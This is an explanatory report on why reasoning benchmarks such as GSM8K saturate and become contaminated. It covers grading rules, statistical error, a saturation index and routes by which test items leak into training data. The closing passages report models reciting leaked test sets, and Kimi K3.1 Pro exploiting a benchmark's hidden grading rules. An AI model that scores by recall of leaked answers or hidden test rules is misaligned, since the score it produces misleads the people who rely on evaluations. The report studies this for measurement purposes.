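# Benchmark saturation and contamination: why reasoning tests lose value and whether generated questions can prevent it

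## Reasoning benchmarks and the life of a test

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions used to compare AI models. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and companies and governments consult these scores when deciding which models to use and how to regulate them. Benchmarks have also shaped research. In 2012, an eight-layer neural network beat its rivals by a wide margin on ImageNet, a benchmark for classifying images. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), that result set off the turn to deep learning.

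Reasoning benchmarks test models on questions that take several steps to answer, such as arithmetic word problems, competition mathematics and logic puzzles. A benchmark can lose its value because the best models all score too high and too close together to be ranked, or because the questions were in the models' training data and the scores overstate what the models can do. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field, says that tests their makers expected to stay hard for years now stop being useful within months.

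### Items, answers and grading

GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems that OpenAI released in 2021, is a good running example because researchers have documented almost every stage of its life. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) describes how paid writers composed about 8,500 problems, each needing two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. About 7,500 were for training models and 1,000 for testing them. Separate training and test sets are standard in machine learning. As the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems explains in introducing *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, developers may use the training set however they like, and models are ranked by their results on the test set.

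Each question in the test set, called an item, has a reference answer, and the benchmark has a grading rule that determines whether a model's response matches it. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu et al., 2025) reproduces a GSM8K item in which Peter buys 20 popsicles at $0.25 each and 4 ice cream bars at $0.50 each, and the task is to find how many dollars he pays in total. The popsicles cost 20 × $0.25 = $5 and the ice cream bars cost 4 × $0.50 = $2, so he pays $7. A model usually writes out steps like these before it gives its answer. A grading program then takes the last number in the response and compares it with the reference answer, 7. A match earns one point and anything else earns zero. The benchmark score is the average over all items, so a model that answers 950 of 1,000 items correctly scores 95%.

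The popsicle item is easy, but some models lost the point because the grading program accepted "$7" and rejected "$7.00". Truong and colleagues found that the same program rejected "15.0" when the reference answer was "15", and sometimes graded a number that the model had only repeated from the question. A score therefore depends on the grading rule as well as the model. The last-number rule, which treats the last number in a response as the answer, is still in use. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* kept it to match an earlier experiment when testing Claude Opus 4.6 and two other models on a variant of GSM8K.

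### The score as an estimate

The 1,000 items represent all the grade-school problems that somebody might have written. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, bases the statistics of benchmarks on this assumption and treats the items as a random draw from a very large, unseen pool of questions. The goal is to measure the model's average over the whole pool, which the test score estimates. A different draw would have given a somewhat different score.

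The standard error measures how much the score would typically vary from draw to draw. When every item earns either one point or none, it is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}}$$

where *s* is the score as a fraction and *n* is the number of items. Take a score of 95% on 1,000 items. Then *s*(1 − *s*) is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475, dividing by 1,000 gives 0.0000475, and the square root is about 0.0069, or 0.7 percentage points. The customary 95% interval reaches 1.96 standard errors to either side, here from 93.6% to 96.4%. A rival that scored 94.5% might well be the better model. On a test of only 100 items the standard error would be 2.2 points, and because *n* sits under a square root, halving the error takes four times as many items.

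The formula assumes that items are independent, but they often aren't. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage is likely to miss several questions at once. When Miller allowed for this, the standard error for one of Anthropic's models rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. Scores also vary because developers usually set models to generate words partly at random, so a second run can produce different answers. In an idealised case that Miller works through, with items spread evenly from very easy to very hard, this randomness accounts for two thirds of the variance. Asking each question many times can average that part away, but the remaining third comes from the choice of items, and only more items will reduce it.

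Published comparisons often neglect statistical uncertainty. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for calculating it, re-analyses one public leaderboard and finds that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models are not statistically significant. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's result that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small.

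Even a correct standard error measures only random sampling error. Wrong reference answers and questions the model has seen before bias the score, and adding more questions with the same faults reduces the standard error without removing the bias.

### How a model is trained

A language model contains a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. In the first and longest phase of training, the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text in an enormous collection, much of it copied from the web. The training program compares the predictions with the actual text and adjusts the parameters to make the correct continuation slightly more likely. After this training, the model can continue most kinds of text plausibly and can reproduce some passages nearly word for word, especially those that occur often.

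Developers then train reasoning models on problems with checkable answers. The model writes several attempts at a problem, a program checks them, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, learned to reason largely in this way. Stanford HAI describes the method as comparing groups of the model's outputs against rules fixed in advance.

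A model's training data is everything it learns from in either phase, and its training cutoff is the date after which no text entered that data. Test items can get in during either phase. A public benchmark is a file on the web, usually with its answers attached, and Scale Labs, the research arm of the data company Scale AI, warns that some models do artificially well on public tests for this reason. The practice phase may be even more exposed, because a benchmark item with a reference answer is already in the form that practice requires. A test that appears after a model's cutoff is safer, though its writers may have borrowed from older problems that were already online.

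### Working out an answer and recalling it

For some tests, prior exposure is hardly a defect. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) quotes an item from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, that asks for the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof. The item tests recall, because someone who has never met the answer, "appeal to ignorance", could not derive it.

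The question about Peter's popsicles, by contrast, is meant to test whether a model can plan and carry out a short calculation, but a model that has stored "7" as the text that follows the question gets the same point. Nwadike and colleagues distinguish memorisation, which reproduces a text almost exactly, from comprehension, in which learned associations complete a familiar pattern even if the wording changes. They use "reasoning" to mean a search through intermediate steps, whose number depends on the problem. All three can produce the right answer. To show how one can gradually become another, they imagine one model that has seen three GSM8K-style problems and another that has seen 10,000. The first may still have to reason through its fourth problem, while the second may solve its 10,001st by something closer to completing a familiar pattern, even if neither has seen the test problem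 before.

A pupil who has practiced 10,000 word problems and now solves the next one at a glance does seem to have learned arithmetic, and the difference between recognizing a familiar pattern and reasoning is probably one of degree. But the narrower question for benchmark users is whether a model's success will carry over to problems it has not seen, and they can't determine that from its average score on old items.

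A model's written steps offer some evidence of whether it is reasoning or recalling answers. When Cobbe and colleagues trained a 6-billion-parameter model to give the final answer without intermediate steps, its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 20.6% to 5.2%. A model that was recalling answers would have had little need for the steps, and the problems were new in 2021, so there was little to recall. Nwadike and colleagues want evaluators to grade the steps routinely. This works only if the steps reflect how the model reached its answer, which is hard to establish. Most benchmarks still grade only the final answer, although Cobbe and colleagues noted that flawed reasoning sometimes leads to a correct one.

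### From release to replacement

*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) describes a life cycle that most benchmarks share. Researchers build a test on which current models score below 50%. Scores climb and then level off at around 90 to 95%. People then blame the remaining errors on faults in the test and move on to something harder.

GSM8K fits the description closely. When OpenAI released the test, it reported that a small sample of children aged nine to twelve had scored 60% on a set of the problems and that its best system had scored 55%. Cobbe and colleagues extrapolated from ordinary training on the full problem set and estimated that a model would need 10<sup>16</sup> parameters to score 80%, more than 50,000 times as many as the largest model they tested. Better methods made a model of that size unnecessary, and by January 2025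 the leading models scored about 95%.

A benchmark becomes more useful to each developer as more of its competitors report it, so a few tests become standard while many others fade. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) counted 190 different benchmarks in 61 reports that major developers issued between 2022 and late 2025. The paper treated a benchmark from those reports as being in sustained use only if it appeared at least five times.

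As scores rise, the top models bunch together, and the number of benchmarks that count as saturated depends on the definition. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025) calls a test saturated once any model reaches 80%, and by that standard nearly all the pre-2025 benchmarks it surveyed qualified. But an 80% score can leave plenty of room for one model to beat another. Akhtar and colleagues instead look at whether the gaps among the top five models exceed the sampling error, and on their index 29 of 60 benchmarks were highly saturated. On GSM8K, several models scored near 95% with a standard error of 0.7 points, so the ranking of the top models was largely noise, and some developers stopped reporting GSM8K scores.

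Audits tend to come at this late stage, because the few points that models still lose are then comparable to the share of faulty items. GSM8K's creators estimated that fewer than 2% of its problems contained serious errors. Vendrow and colleagues give a figure of 5% in their text, but their tally for a sample of 300 items lists 26 removed and one relabelled, which is 9%. Truong and colleagues found a similar share in the same group's annotations, with 88 invalid items out of 997. If about 9% of the items are faulty and the best models miss only 5%, then the models are matching the reference answer on some questions that have no sound answer. They may interpret an unclear question as its writer did, or they may have seen the answer before.

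Faulty items can also change a ranking. Truong and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom in one comparison on GSM8K and second from the top after the benchmark was revised. Such a jump is possible when models have similar scores, since a modest number of items then separates the top of the table from the bottom.

Researchers usually replace a saturated test with a harder one. Mathematics and science tests for language models have moved from primary school through secondary school and college to graduate level. The best models all started below 50% on the well-known examples that Vendrow and colleagues list. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that the best models score between 0.1% and 10% on a new benchmark at the start, and notes that early image tests such as ImageNet drove progress for years, while tests today last months. New benchmarks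 can also repeat the errors of old ones. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) finds that reasoning errors in GSM8K carried over into later benchmarks built on it, sometimes across many generated variants, because the later developers assumed the original answers were correct. Vendrow and colleagues argue that because the field drops a test at 95%, developers have little reason to pursue the last 5%. Using cleaned versions of fifteen old benchmarks, they found that for most tasks, no leading model of early 2025 achieved a perfect score.

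A test is saturated when the best models score near the highest the test allows and nobody can reliably tell them apart. It is contaminated when a model's training data includes its items, their answers or close variants of them. Either can occur alone. A secret test of two-digit sums would saturate at once, without any leak, because the models can add. Akhtar and colleagues stress that saturation of a valid test may simply mean that models have mastered the task. A leak might lift a model from 10% to 20% on a very hard test, which would still be far from saturated. The two often occur together, because an old public test has had time for both and leaked answers raise scores towards the maximum sooner. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* points out that when models do well on an old test but badly on its replacement, the new items may be harder or contamination may have inflated the earlier scores.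 The drop alone doesn't show which explanation is right, because the new test changed both the difficulty and the models' prior exposure.

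## How a benchmark stops telling models apart

Saturation is easier to establish than contamination because it requires only published scores, not knowledge of what the models trained on. An item helps rank two models only if one solves it and the other doesn't. As models improve, the leaders all solve more of the same items, and their ranking comes to depend on the few that are left. If two models score 95% and 93% on a 400-item test, the first leads by a net eight items.

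### Saturation and stagnation

A test is saturated when the top models can't be told apart and score near its ceiling. Akhtar and colleagues call a test stagnant when the top models can't be told apart but their scores are not near the ceiling.

A stagnant test can start to separate models again if the leading models all lack the same ability and a new method supplies it. Akhtar and colleagues give the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, as an example in the slides for their conference talk. But scores can also stall in the middle of the scale because the test is noisy or insensitive, in which case researchers need a better test.

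Neither condition refers to human performance. Akhtar and colleagues reject some earlier definitions that called a test saturated once models matched people, because human baselines are often missing or inconsistent and because models that have passed the human level can still differ from one another. On GSM8K, for example, the children OpenAI tested scored 60%, which left 40 percentage points for ranking models that did better.

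### The saturation index

To turn the first condition into a number, Akhtar and colleagues take the best score on a benchmark's leaderboard, *s*<sub>1</sub>, and the fifth best, *s*<sub>5</sub>, and compare the gap between them with its standard error. Each score's standard error follows the usual formula for items that earn one point or none, except that an effective size replaces the number of items *n*:

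$$SE(s) = \sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n_{\text{eff}}}}, \qquad n_{\text{eff}} = n^{0.5}$$

The two errors combine into the standard error of the gap. Dividing the gap by that error gives *R*, and *R* gives the index *S*:

$$SE_{\Delta} = \sqrt{SE(s_1)^2 + SE(s_5)^2}, \qquad R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{SE_{\Delta}}, \qquad S = e^{-R^2}$$

If the first and fifth models tie, *R* is 0 and *S* is 1. As the gap grows relative to the error, *S* falls towards 0. The study labels saturation very low when *S* is below 0.01, low from 0.01 to 0.3, moderate from 0.3 to 0.7, high from 0.7 to 0.9, and very high above 0.9.

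If the best model scores 95% on the same 400-item test and the fifth scores 93%, the gap between them is 2 points. The effective size is the square root of 400, or 20. For the best model, *s*(1 − *s*) is 0.0475, and dividing by 20 gives 0.0024. For the fifth, 0.0651 divided by 20 gives 0.0033. The sum is 0.0056 and its square root is 0.075, so the gap has a standard error of 7.5 points. *R* is then 0.27 and *S* is 0.93, which is very high saturation.

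If the calculation uses all 400 items, the standard error shrinks to 1.7 points, *R* rises to 1.19 and *S* drops to 0.24, which counts as low saturation even though the test and the two scores are the same.

Much therefore depends on using the square root of the number of items. Akhtar and colleagues introduced it because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and the ordinary formula would give the largest ones such small errors that they would hardly ever register as saturated. That reason is practical rather than statistical, since a bigger test does measure more precisely. Some reduction in the item count is fair because items overlap. But when Miller allowed for the overlap in DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, the standard error roughly tripled, which is equivalent to cutting its 9,622 items to about 1,040, whereas the square-root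 rule would cut them to 98. Leaderboards also mix scores from different test set-ups, which may justify a further reduction, though the square root is only a guess at its size.

The study covers five real benchmarks: MATH-500 (competition mathematics), LiveBench (a broad test that its makers update with new questions), LiveCodeBench (programming), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level academic questions). The last column below shows the index recalculated from the published figures with every item counted.

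| Benchmark | Items | Gap, first to fifth (points) | *S* as published | *S* with every item counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | below 0.01 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | below 0.01 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | below 0.01 |

Every benchmark's label changes, although their order stays nearly the same. LiveCodeBench's gap is 2.9 ordinary standard errors, well above the usual threshold of 1.96, yet the study lists it as highly saturated. With the square root, even the 11.4-point gap on Humanity's Last Exam is only 1.23 standard errors and fails the study's own test for a real difference, although the accompanying text describes that benchmark as strongly able to tell models apart.

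The labels can also mislead in the other direction. At the threshold of 1.96, *S* is about 0.02, so a benchmark at 0.24 is labelled as having low saturation even though its first and fifth models are still too close to separate with confidence, as in the invented test with all 400 items counted.

Akhtar and colleagues tested how much their settings affected the results. When they counted every item instead of the square root, the ranking of the 60 benchmarks by saturation stayed much the same, with a correlation of 0.92, but only 18.3% of the benchmarks (11 of 60) kept their label. Treating every benchmark as having a single item gave a correlation of 0.88, and 23.3% kept their label. Using the third-best model instead of the fifth gave a correlation of 0.92, and 48.3% kept their label. They note that most benchmarks moved only to a neighbouring label. These results give some support to claims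 that one benchmark is more saturated than another, but less to a count of how many are saturated. Counting every item can only lower *S*, so it would reduce that count.

The index leaves out the second condition, closeness to the ceiling, because it uses the highest observed score as a stand-in for the ceiling. The leading model is therefore at the ceiling by definition, and *S* measures how closely scores cluster at the top, whether or not any headroom remains. LiveBench gets 0.99 even though its leaders score about 79%, and Akhtar and colleagues themselves describe it as stagnating.

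### What sixty benchmarks have in common

The study covers 60 text-only benchmarks, aged 1 to 114 months, which 23 researchers annotated by hand. *S* is at least 0.7 on 29 of them, and at least 0.9 on 14 of those. Given the last point, the 29 must include some stagnant tests as well as saturated ones.

Older benchmarks are somewhat more likely to be highly saturated. The share with high or very high saturation is 42.9% for benchmarks under 24 months old and 54.5% for those over 60 months, and the mean saturation index for the three age groups, from youngest to oldest, is 0.51, 0.52 and 0.60. Akhtar and colleagues report that this trend is not statistically significant. With 60 benchmarks split into three groups of about 20, the difference between two such percentages has a standard error of about 16 points, which is larger than the observed difference of 11.6 points.

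Akhtar and colleagues nevertheless name age and the number of items as the two strongest predictors, based on a regression on all the properties together that accounts for 88% of the variation in the index. The effect of the number of items is partly built in, because *n* is in the denominator of the standard error, so a larger test automatically gets a lower index for the same scores. The age effect doesn't have this problem, but they acknowledge that their data can't identify its cause. They suggest that developers keep optimising against a fixed target until the scores bunch together. Models have also improved over those years, and they have had longer to overtake an old test. The selection of benchmarks may also hide part of the age effect, because only those with an up-to-date leaderboard were included, and developers tend to abandon tests that saturated long ago.

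Popularity seems to matter little in itself. Benchmarks with more citations are more saturated, but the association is no longer significant after adjusting for age. How often a benchmark appears in developers' reports has almost no association with the index.

People building new tests will want to use the results on design, but these vary a lot in strength. The boldest concerns hidden test sets, where the owner doesn't publish the items. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between hidden and public benchmarks, and in their slides they list the protective effect of hidden sets as a myth. But only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were hidden. If two of those four had been saturated, the 95% interval for the true saturation rate would have run from about 7% to 93%. In any case, hiding the items is a defence against leaks and can't stop models from getting better at the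 task, so a hidden test that saturates may still have done what its owner wanted.

The evidence on answer formats is stronger. The comparison covered 28 benchmarks with closed answers, such as multiple choice, and 31 with open answers. The two groups were similar in age and hardly differed in saturation. However, with groups of this size, the comparison could reliably detect only a difference of about 36 points or more.

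The result on templates is the most relevant to whether generated questions can help. The study compares 14 templated benchmarks with 46 others and finds no significant difference (*p* = 0.10). If templates had no effect, a difference at least this large would still turn up one time in ten, so the result is weak evidence for an effect rather than evidence against one. More importantly, the annotators called a benchmark templated if its questions share a fixed phrasing, such as "What is the capital of…?", even if the list of questions never changes. The comparison therefore doesn't show what happens when a program fills in the template with new values for each test.

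Wholly synthetic benchmarks, whose items come from a program or a model, currently show low saturation. But most of them are recent, and Akhtar and colleagues decline to conclude that synthetic generation causes the low saturation. Multilingual benchmarks look more durable than English-only ones, but age confounds this comparison too, because the multilingual benchmarks are 16 months younger on average.

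Expert curation is the only design choice reported to have an effect in the study's abstract. Benchmarks put together by experts were less saturated than others of comparable age, and a few, including BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, have stayed unsaturated despite long exposure. Here too the groups differ in age, a limitation noted in the paper. A simpler explanation is that experts tend to write harder questions. The regression doesn't control for how hard a benchmark was at release, so a hard test written by amateurs might last just as long.

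### Wrong reference answers lower the ceiling

Developers usually measure headroom from 100%, but few tests allow a model to get there honestly. If a share *e* of the items is faulty, and a model that makes no mistakes of its own still matches the reference answer on a share *g* of those, the highest score it can expect is

$$\text{ceiling} = 1 - e(1 - g)$$

On GSM8K, annotators marked 88 of 997 items invalid, so *e* is 8.8%. A flawless model that never matched the reference answer on those items would score 91.2%, and a model can score higher only by matching some of those answers. The leading models of early 2025 scored about 95%, so even if they got every sound item right, they must have matched the reference answer on at least 43% of the invalid ones.

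Invalid questions can put a benchmark's ceiling below 100%, as in GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. labindex.pages.dev, a site that describes AI benchmarks, cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that 5 to 10% of the questions are invalid and that the ceiling is therefore about 95%. The formula gives a similar result, between 92.5% and 96.3%, if a model has a one in four chance of guessing the keyed option on an invalid question. The same site lists the top models at 94.3%. That is 5.7 points below a perfect score but may be less than one point below the ceiling, and the standard error of a score that high on 198 questions is 1.6 points.

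In the leaderboard snapshot that Akhtar and colleagues used, the top five models on GPQA Diamond scored between 82.9% and 87.7%. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models independently, dropped GPQA Diamond from its composite index in September 2026 because the benchmark was saturated.

Faulty items also add noise where the real differences between models are smallest. Suppose that 36 of the 400 items in the invented test are faulty, and that two models solve 99% and 97% of the other 364. The better model leads by about seven items. If each model matches the reference answer on about 43% of the faulty items, more or less at random, chance will typically shift the gap between them by four items. The better model will usually still score higher, but not always, and its lead may range from three to eleven items even if neither model changes.

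Forty of the study's 60 benchmarks have documented problems, including contamination as well as wrong answers. These benchmarks look more saturated than the rest, but they are also older, at 51.5 months on average against 30.9, so critics have had longer to find the problems. People also tend to audit a test once its scores have levelled off, so saturation may lead to the discovery of faults as much as it results from them.

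### Humanity's Last Exam

The speed of this process is clearest on a test built to be as hard as possible. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI released Humanity's Last Exam on 23 January 2025 with 3,000 questions by specialists in mathematics, the sciences and the humanities, and later cut it to 2,500. In *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) report that OpenAI's o1 scored 8.0% on the full set, and they thought models might pass 50% by the end of 2025. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2%, a rise of 66 points in 22 months. The peer-reviewed paper, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), appeared in *Nature* a year after the test's release, more than halfway through that period.

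The two scores are not quite comparable. Claude Fable 5.2 could use tools, which can include web search and code execution, and obscure questions are easier for a model that can look things up. The low starting score was also partly a result of how the organisers chose the questions. They tried candidate questions on existing models and kept those the models failed, so any model of that generation was bound to score close to zero. Tools and question selection do not account for a rise to 74%, but the selection means that 8% was not a neutral measure of how much the models of January 2025 knew.

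A benchmark with fast-rising scores is not necessarily saturated. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam were climbing quickly, but the test still ranked models well. In the snapshot that Akhtar and colleagues used, the best model led the fifth by 11.4 points, or 8.7 ordinary standard errors.

The two organisations have since produced HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 500 reasoning questions and 500 knowledge questions. Artificial Analysis adopted it in place of the original in October 2026. Each model gets one attempt at each question, without tools, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 68% and GPT-6 Astra second with 64%. The standard error of that gap is about 2.1 points, so the gap falls just short of the customary threshold for statistical significance.

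Splitting the HLE-Diamond score by question type shows that the top two models differ in knowledge. Claude Opus 5.5 got 58% on the knowledge questions and GPT-6 Astra got 50%, a gap that is statistically significant by the ordinary formula. Both got 78% on the reasoning questions, so the benchmark can't rank them on reasoning, even though 22 points nominally remain to be gained there.

The same benchmark still separates models further down the table, where Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, scored 37%. Saturation depends on which models are being compared. GSM8K can no longer rank the leading models, but it may still be useful to someone training a small model to run on a phone.

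Removing easy questions can also make a test look less saturated than it is. CritPt v2 is a set of 70 research-level physics questions, and Artificial Analysis leaves out the 30 that seven frontier models solved in all five attempts. On the other 40, GPT-6 Astra scores 72% and Claude Opus 5.5 scores 61%. If both models would solve the omitted 30 every time, their scores on the full set would be 84% and 78%. Dropping the easy questions therefore nearly doubles the gap, from 6 points to 11, and leaves much more room for scores to rise. But with fewer questions the standard error grows almost as fast, and by the simple formula *R* rises only from 0.95 to 1.05. Questions that every model solves don't help show which is better, so removing them saves money and makes the chart clearer without making the test much better at ranking these two models. To rank them better, the test would need more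 questions that some leading models can solve and others can't.

### When the models have mastered the skill

Saturation is a loss for anyone who wants to rank models, but many users don't need a ranking. A company that needs a model to total its invoices is better served by five models at 99% than by five spread between 60% and 90%, so for that company a saturated test is good news. Akhtar and colleagues likewise regard saturation as neutral in itself, and as a problem only when the scores bunch together without the models having mastered the task.

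High scores on GSM8K probably reflect mastery, at least in part. Frontier models now do research-level physics, so they should be able to work out the price of 20 popsicles and 4 ice cream bars. The reason to replace such a test is that people can no longer use it to compare the best models, which is true even if contamination didn't raise any of the scores.

A score of 97% doesn't show whether the remaining errors are harmless. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four closely related questions. On single attempts, the top five models scored between 96% and 98%, which is saturation by most standards. When a model had to succeed consistently across a whole family, the same five averaged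 85.8% and ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%.

Part of that drop is arithmetic. A model that gets each question right 97% of the time, with its errors falling at random, will get four in a row right only 89% of the time. The lower figure therefore mostly restates a 3% error rate in terms that matter to a user who needs every answer to be right, rather than revealing a hidden weakness. It is still useful, because the stricter rule widens the spread among five models from 2 points to 12, and with 136 families the standard error of a gap that size is only about 4 points. Kelly and colleagues recovered much of the benchmark's power to rank the leading models by changing how they scored it.

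They also found that 73% of the wrong answers were failures of visual perception, and that extra reasoning time helped far less with these than with text and symbols. The claim of mastery therefore looks fairly strong for elementary reasoning in words, but much weaker for elementary questions about pictures.

A claim of mastery also requires that the scores come from skill. Five models that had memorised a test's answers would cluster near its ceiling just as five that could do the work would, and *S* would be the same for both groups.

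## How test questions reach a model in training

Training data can include an exact copy of a test question, its answer alone, a reworded or translated version, or many similar problems. As the match gets looser, the model can rely less on recall, and it becomes harder to distinguish contamination from learning. A model with access to the web or to files may also find the answers during the test, even if its training data is uncontaminated.

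### Exact copies

A training collection copied from the web can include a whole benchmark file. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, found strong evidence of this in models that had completed only the first phase of training. They gave each of four models a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after it answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote out the next test questions in their original order, with the correct answers. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, it reproduced a misspelling from the original, "examble".

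Qin and colleagues counted an item as leaked only if the output matched the whole question, any answer options and the reference answer, ignoring capitalization and spacing. ERNIE reproduced 96% of HumanEval and 80% of GSM8K by that rule, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% and 0.8%. ERNIE produced the items in their original order, which suggests that it trained on the test files themselves, since problems quoted separately around the web would be unlikely to come out in sequence. A low count is weaker evidence, because a model may have trained on an item without reproducing it under this prompt.

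A model's ability to recite a test doesn't show how much of its score depends on recall. When Qin and colleagues marked every leaked item wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, and it dropped from first to last among the four models. This adjustment assumes that ERNIE could not have solved any leaked item without recall. On GSM8K, the adjustment lowered ERNIE's score from 91.2% to 17.2%, but about 80% of the problems counted as leaked. ERNIE therefore solved about 86% of the problems it didn't recite, compared with 92% of those it did. Either ERNIE can solve most of GSM8K without recall, or it had also seen many of the problems it didn't recite.

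In controlled experiments, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained models of 34 million to 344 million parameters from scratch on data containing 0 to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, which has 5,000 competition problems. Up to 10 copies barely changed the scores, but around 100 copies raised them to near the maximum. When the researchers reworded the problems, or kept the wording and changed the numbers, scores fell back to almost zero. These small models had learned to recite the solutions but had gained no general skill in mathematics.

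Recitation is also less reliable when the answer is long. Suppose a model that picks its words partly at random has a 99.4% chance of continuing a memorised solution correctly at each token, or word fragment. It would recite 100 tokens without error 55% of the time, but 400 tokens only 9% of the time. Schaeffer and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their largest model. With 316 copies in training, added randomness cut accuracy by about 45% on short solutions and by nearly 100% on solutions of 400 tokens.

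### Repetition, model size and forgetting

How many copies of a test question it takes to raise a model's score depends on the model's size and on how much other text it trains on. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, inserted questions from seven benchmarks into training data and held others back for comparison. With 7 billion tokens of training text, 4 copies of a question raised accuracy by 5 percentage points in a model with 124 million parameters and by 20 points in one with 1.6 billion. In a model with 350 million parameters, the gain grew from 11 points with 4 copies to 51 points with 144.

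Training on more text reduced the advantage from leaked questions. A common rule of thumb calls for about 20 tokens of training text per parameter. When the smallest model trained on twice that amount, 12 copies of each question raised its score by 18 points, but at 15 times the amount they made no measurable difference. Bordt and colleagues also placed all the copies in one early stretch of training, then continued with new text. After five times the rule-of-thumb amount of further training, even questions that had appeared 144 times gave the model no advantage.

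Part of the explanation lies in weight decay, a common training setting that shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. If the learning rate is *γ* and the decay setting is *λ*, the share of an early update that directly survives *T* later steps is

$$w = (1-\gamma\lambda)^T \approx e^{-\gamma\lambda T}$$

With *γ* = 0.0003 and *λ* = 0.1, about 5% of an update's direct contribution is left after 100,000 steps. In Bordt and colleagues' small-model tests, the advantage from contamination faded faster than the formula predicts. They estimate that OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, had probably forgotten the data from the first 40% of its training, and that Llama 3 405B, a much larger model from Meta, had probably forgotten the data from the first 10%. The formula covers only an update's direct contribution, but early training also affects everything the model learns later.

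Other experiments broadly agree. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the test on a model with 1 billion parameters, which almost completely forgot minor contamination. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) inserted test items and other texts up to 256 times in the training data of models with up to 8 billion parameters. How well a model memorised a text depended on how often the text appeared relative to the size of the training collection, and models could forget texts that appeared only early in training. But an older study, *Memorization Without Overfitting* (2022), found that models always retained part of a batch of text and that larger models retained more. The difference may come from repeated training on the same data, since some of the advantage from contamination remained when Bordt and colleagues repeatedly trained on the same 100 million tokens.

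These results are only partly reassuring. Copies of a popular benchmark are likely to be scattered throughout a web collection, and Bordt and colleagues found that questions spread evenly over training had the strongest lasting effect. Questions in the later practice phase are also followed by little new text to dilute their effect.

The effect of contamination can also return after it seems to have faded. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) trained four existing models on another 25 billion tokens, with five copies of the GSM8K and MBPP tests (MBPP is a set of introductory Python exercises) among the first 2 billion. By the end, the contaminated models scored about the same as clean versions. But after further training on the benchmarks' ordinary training sets, the contaminated models led by more than 2 points in nearly every comparison, and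 by as much as 4. On a test of about 1,000 items, the difference between two mid-range scores has a standard error of about 2 points, so the main evidence is how often the lead recurred.

The effect of contamination also depended on the kind of further training. After fine-tuning on worked solutions, the contaminated models had an advantage only on the leaked tests. After practice on problems with checkable answers, they also did somewhat better on GSMPlus, an altered version of GSM8K, which suggests that they had learned some skills from the leaked questions that they could apply to other questions.

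### Answers without questions

Training text can contain an answer without the question it belongs to. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) found examples of this in the public training data of Olmo 3, an open model. One MBPP exercise is to write a function that computes the volume of a sphere. The training data includes a one-line C-style function for the same purpose, with no instructions around it. A model that has learned to connect such a function's name with its contents has most of what it needs to solve the exercise. This copy has a bug, however. In C, dividing the whole number 4 by 3 gives 1, so the function returns three quarters of the true volume.

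When a program grades the work, its rules can reveal much of the answer. Terminal-Bench 4.0 gives models command-line tasks and checks the results with hidden tests. One task requires a four-part harmonisation in the style of a Bach chorale but doesn't specify vocal ranges. When Qin and colleagues asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it gave all four ranges that the tests use. During normal work, it stated what appeared to be hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks, while its predecessor, Kimi K3, did so on one.

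Vocal ranges are textbook knowledge, so the model could have guessed in this case. The research group R40, which first reported the behaviour, has stronger evidence. When it edited a task to contradict a hidden rule, the model kept applying that rule, which is hard to explain as a guess from the edited task.

### Rewording, translation and synthetic data

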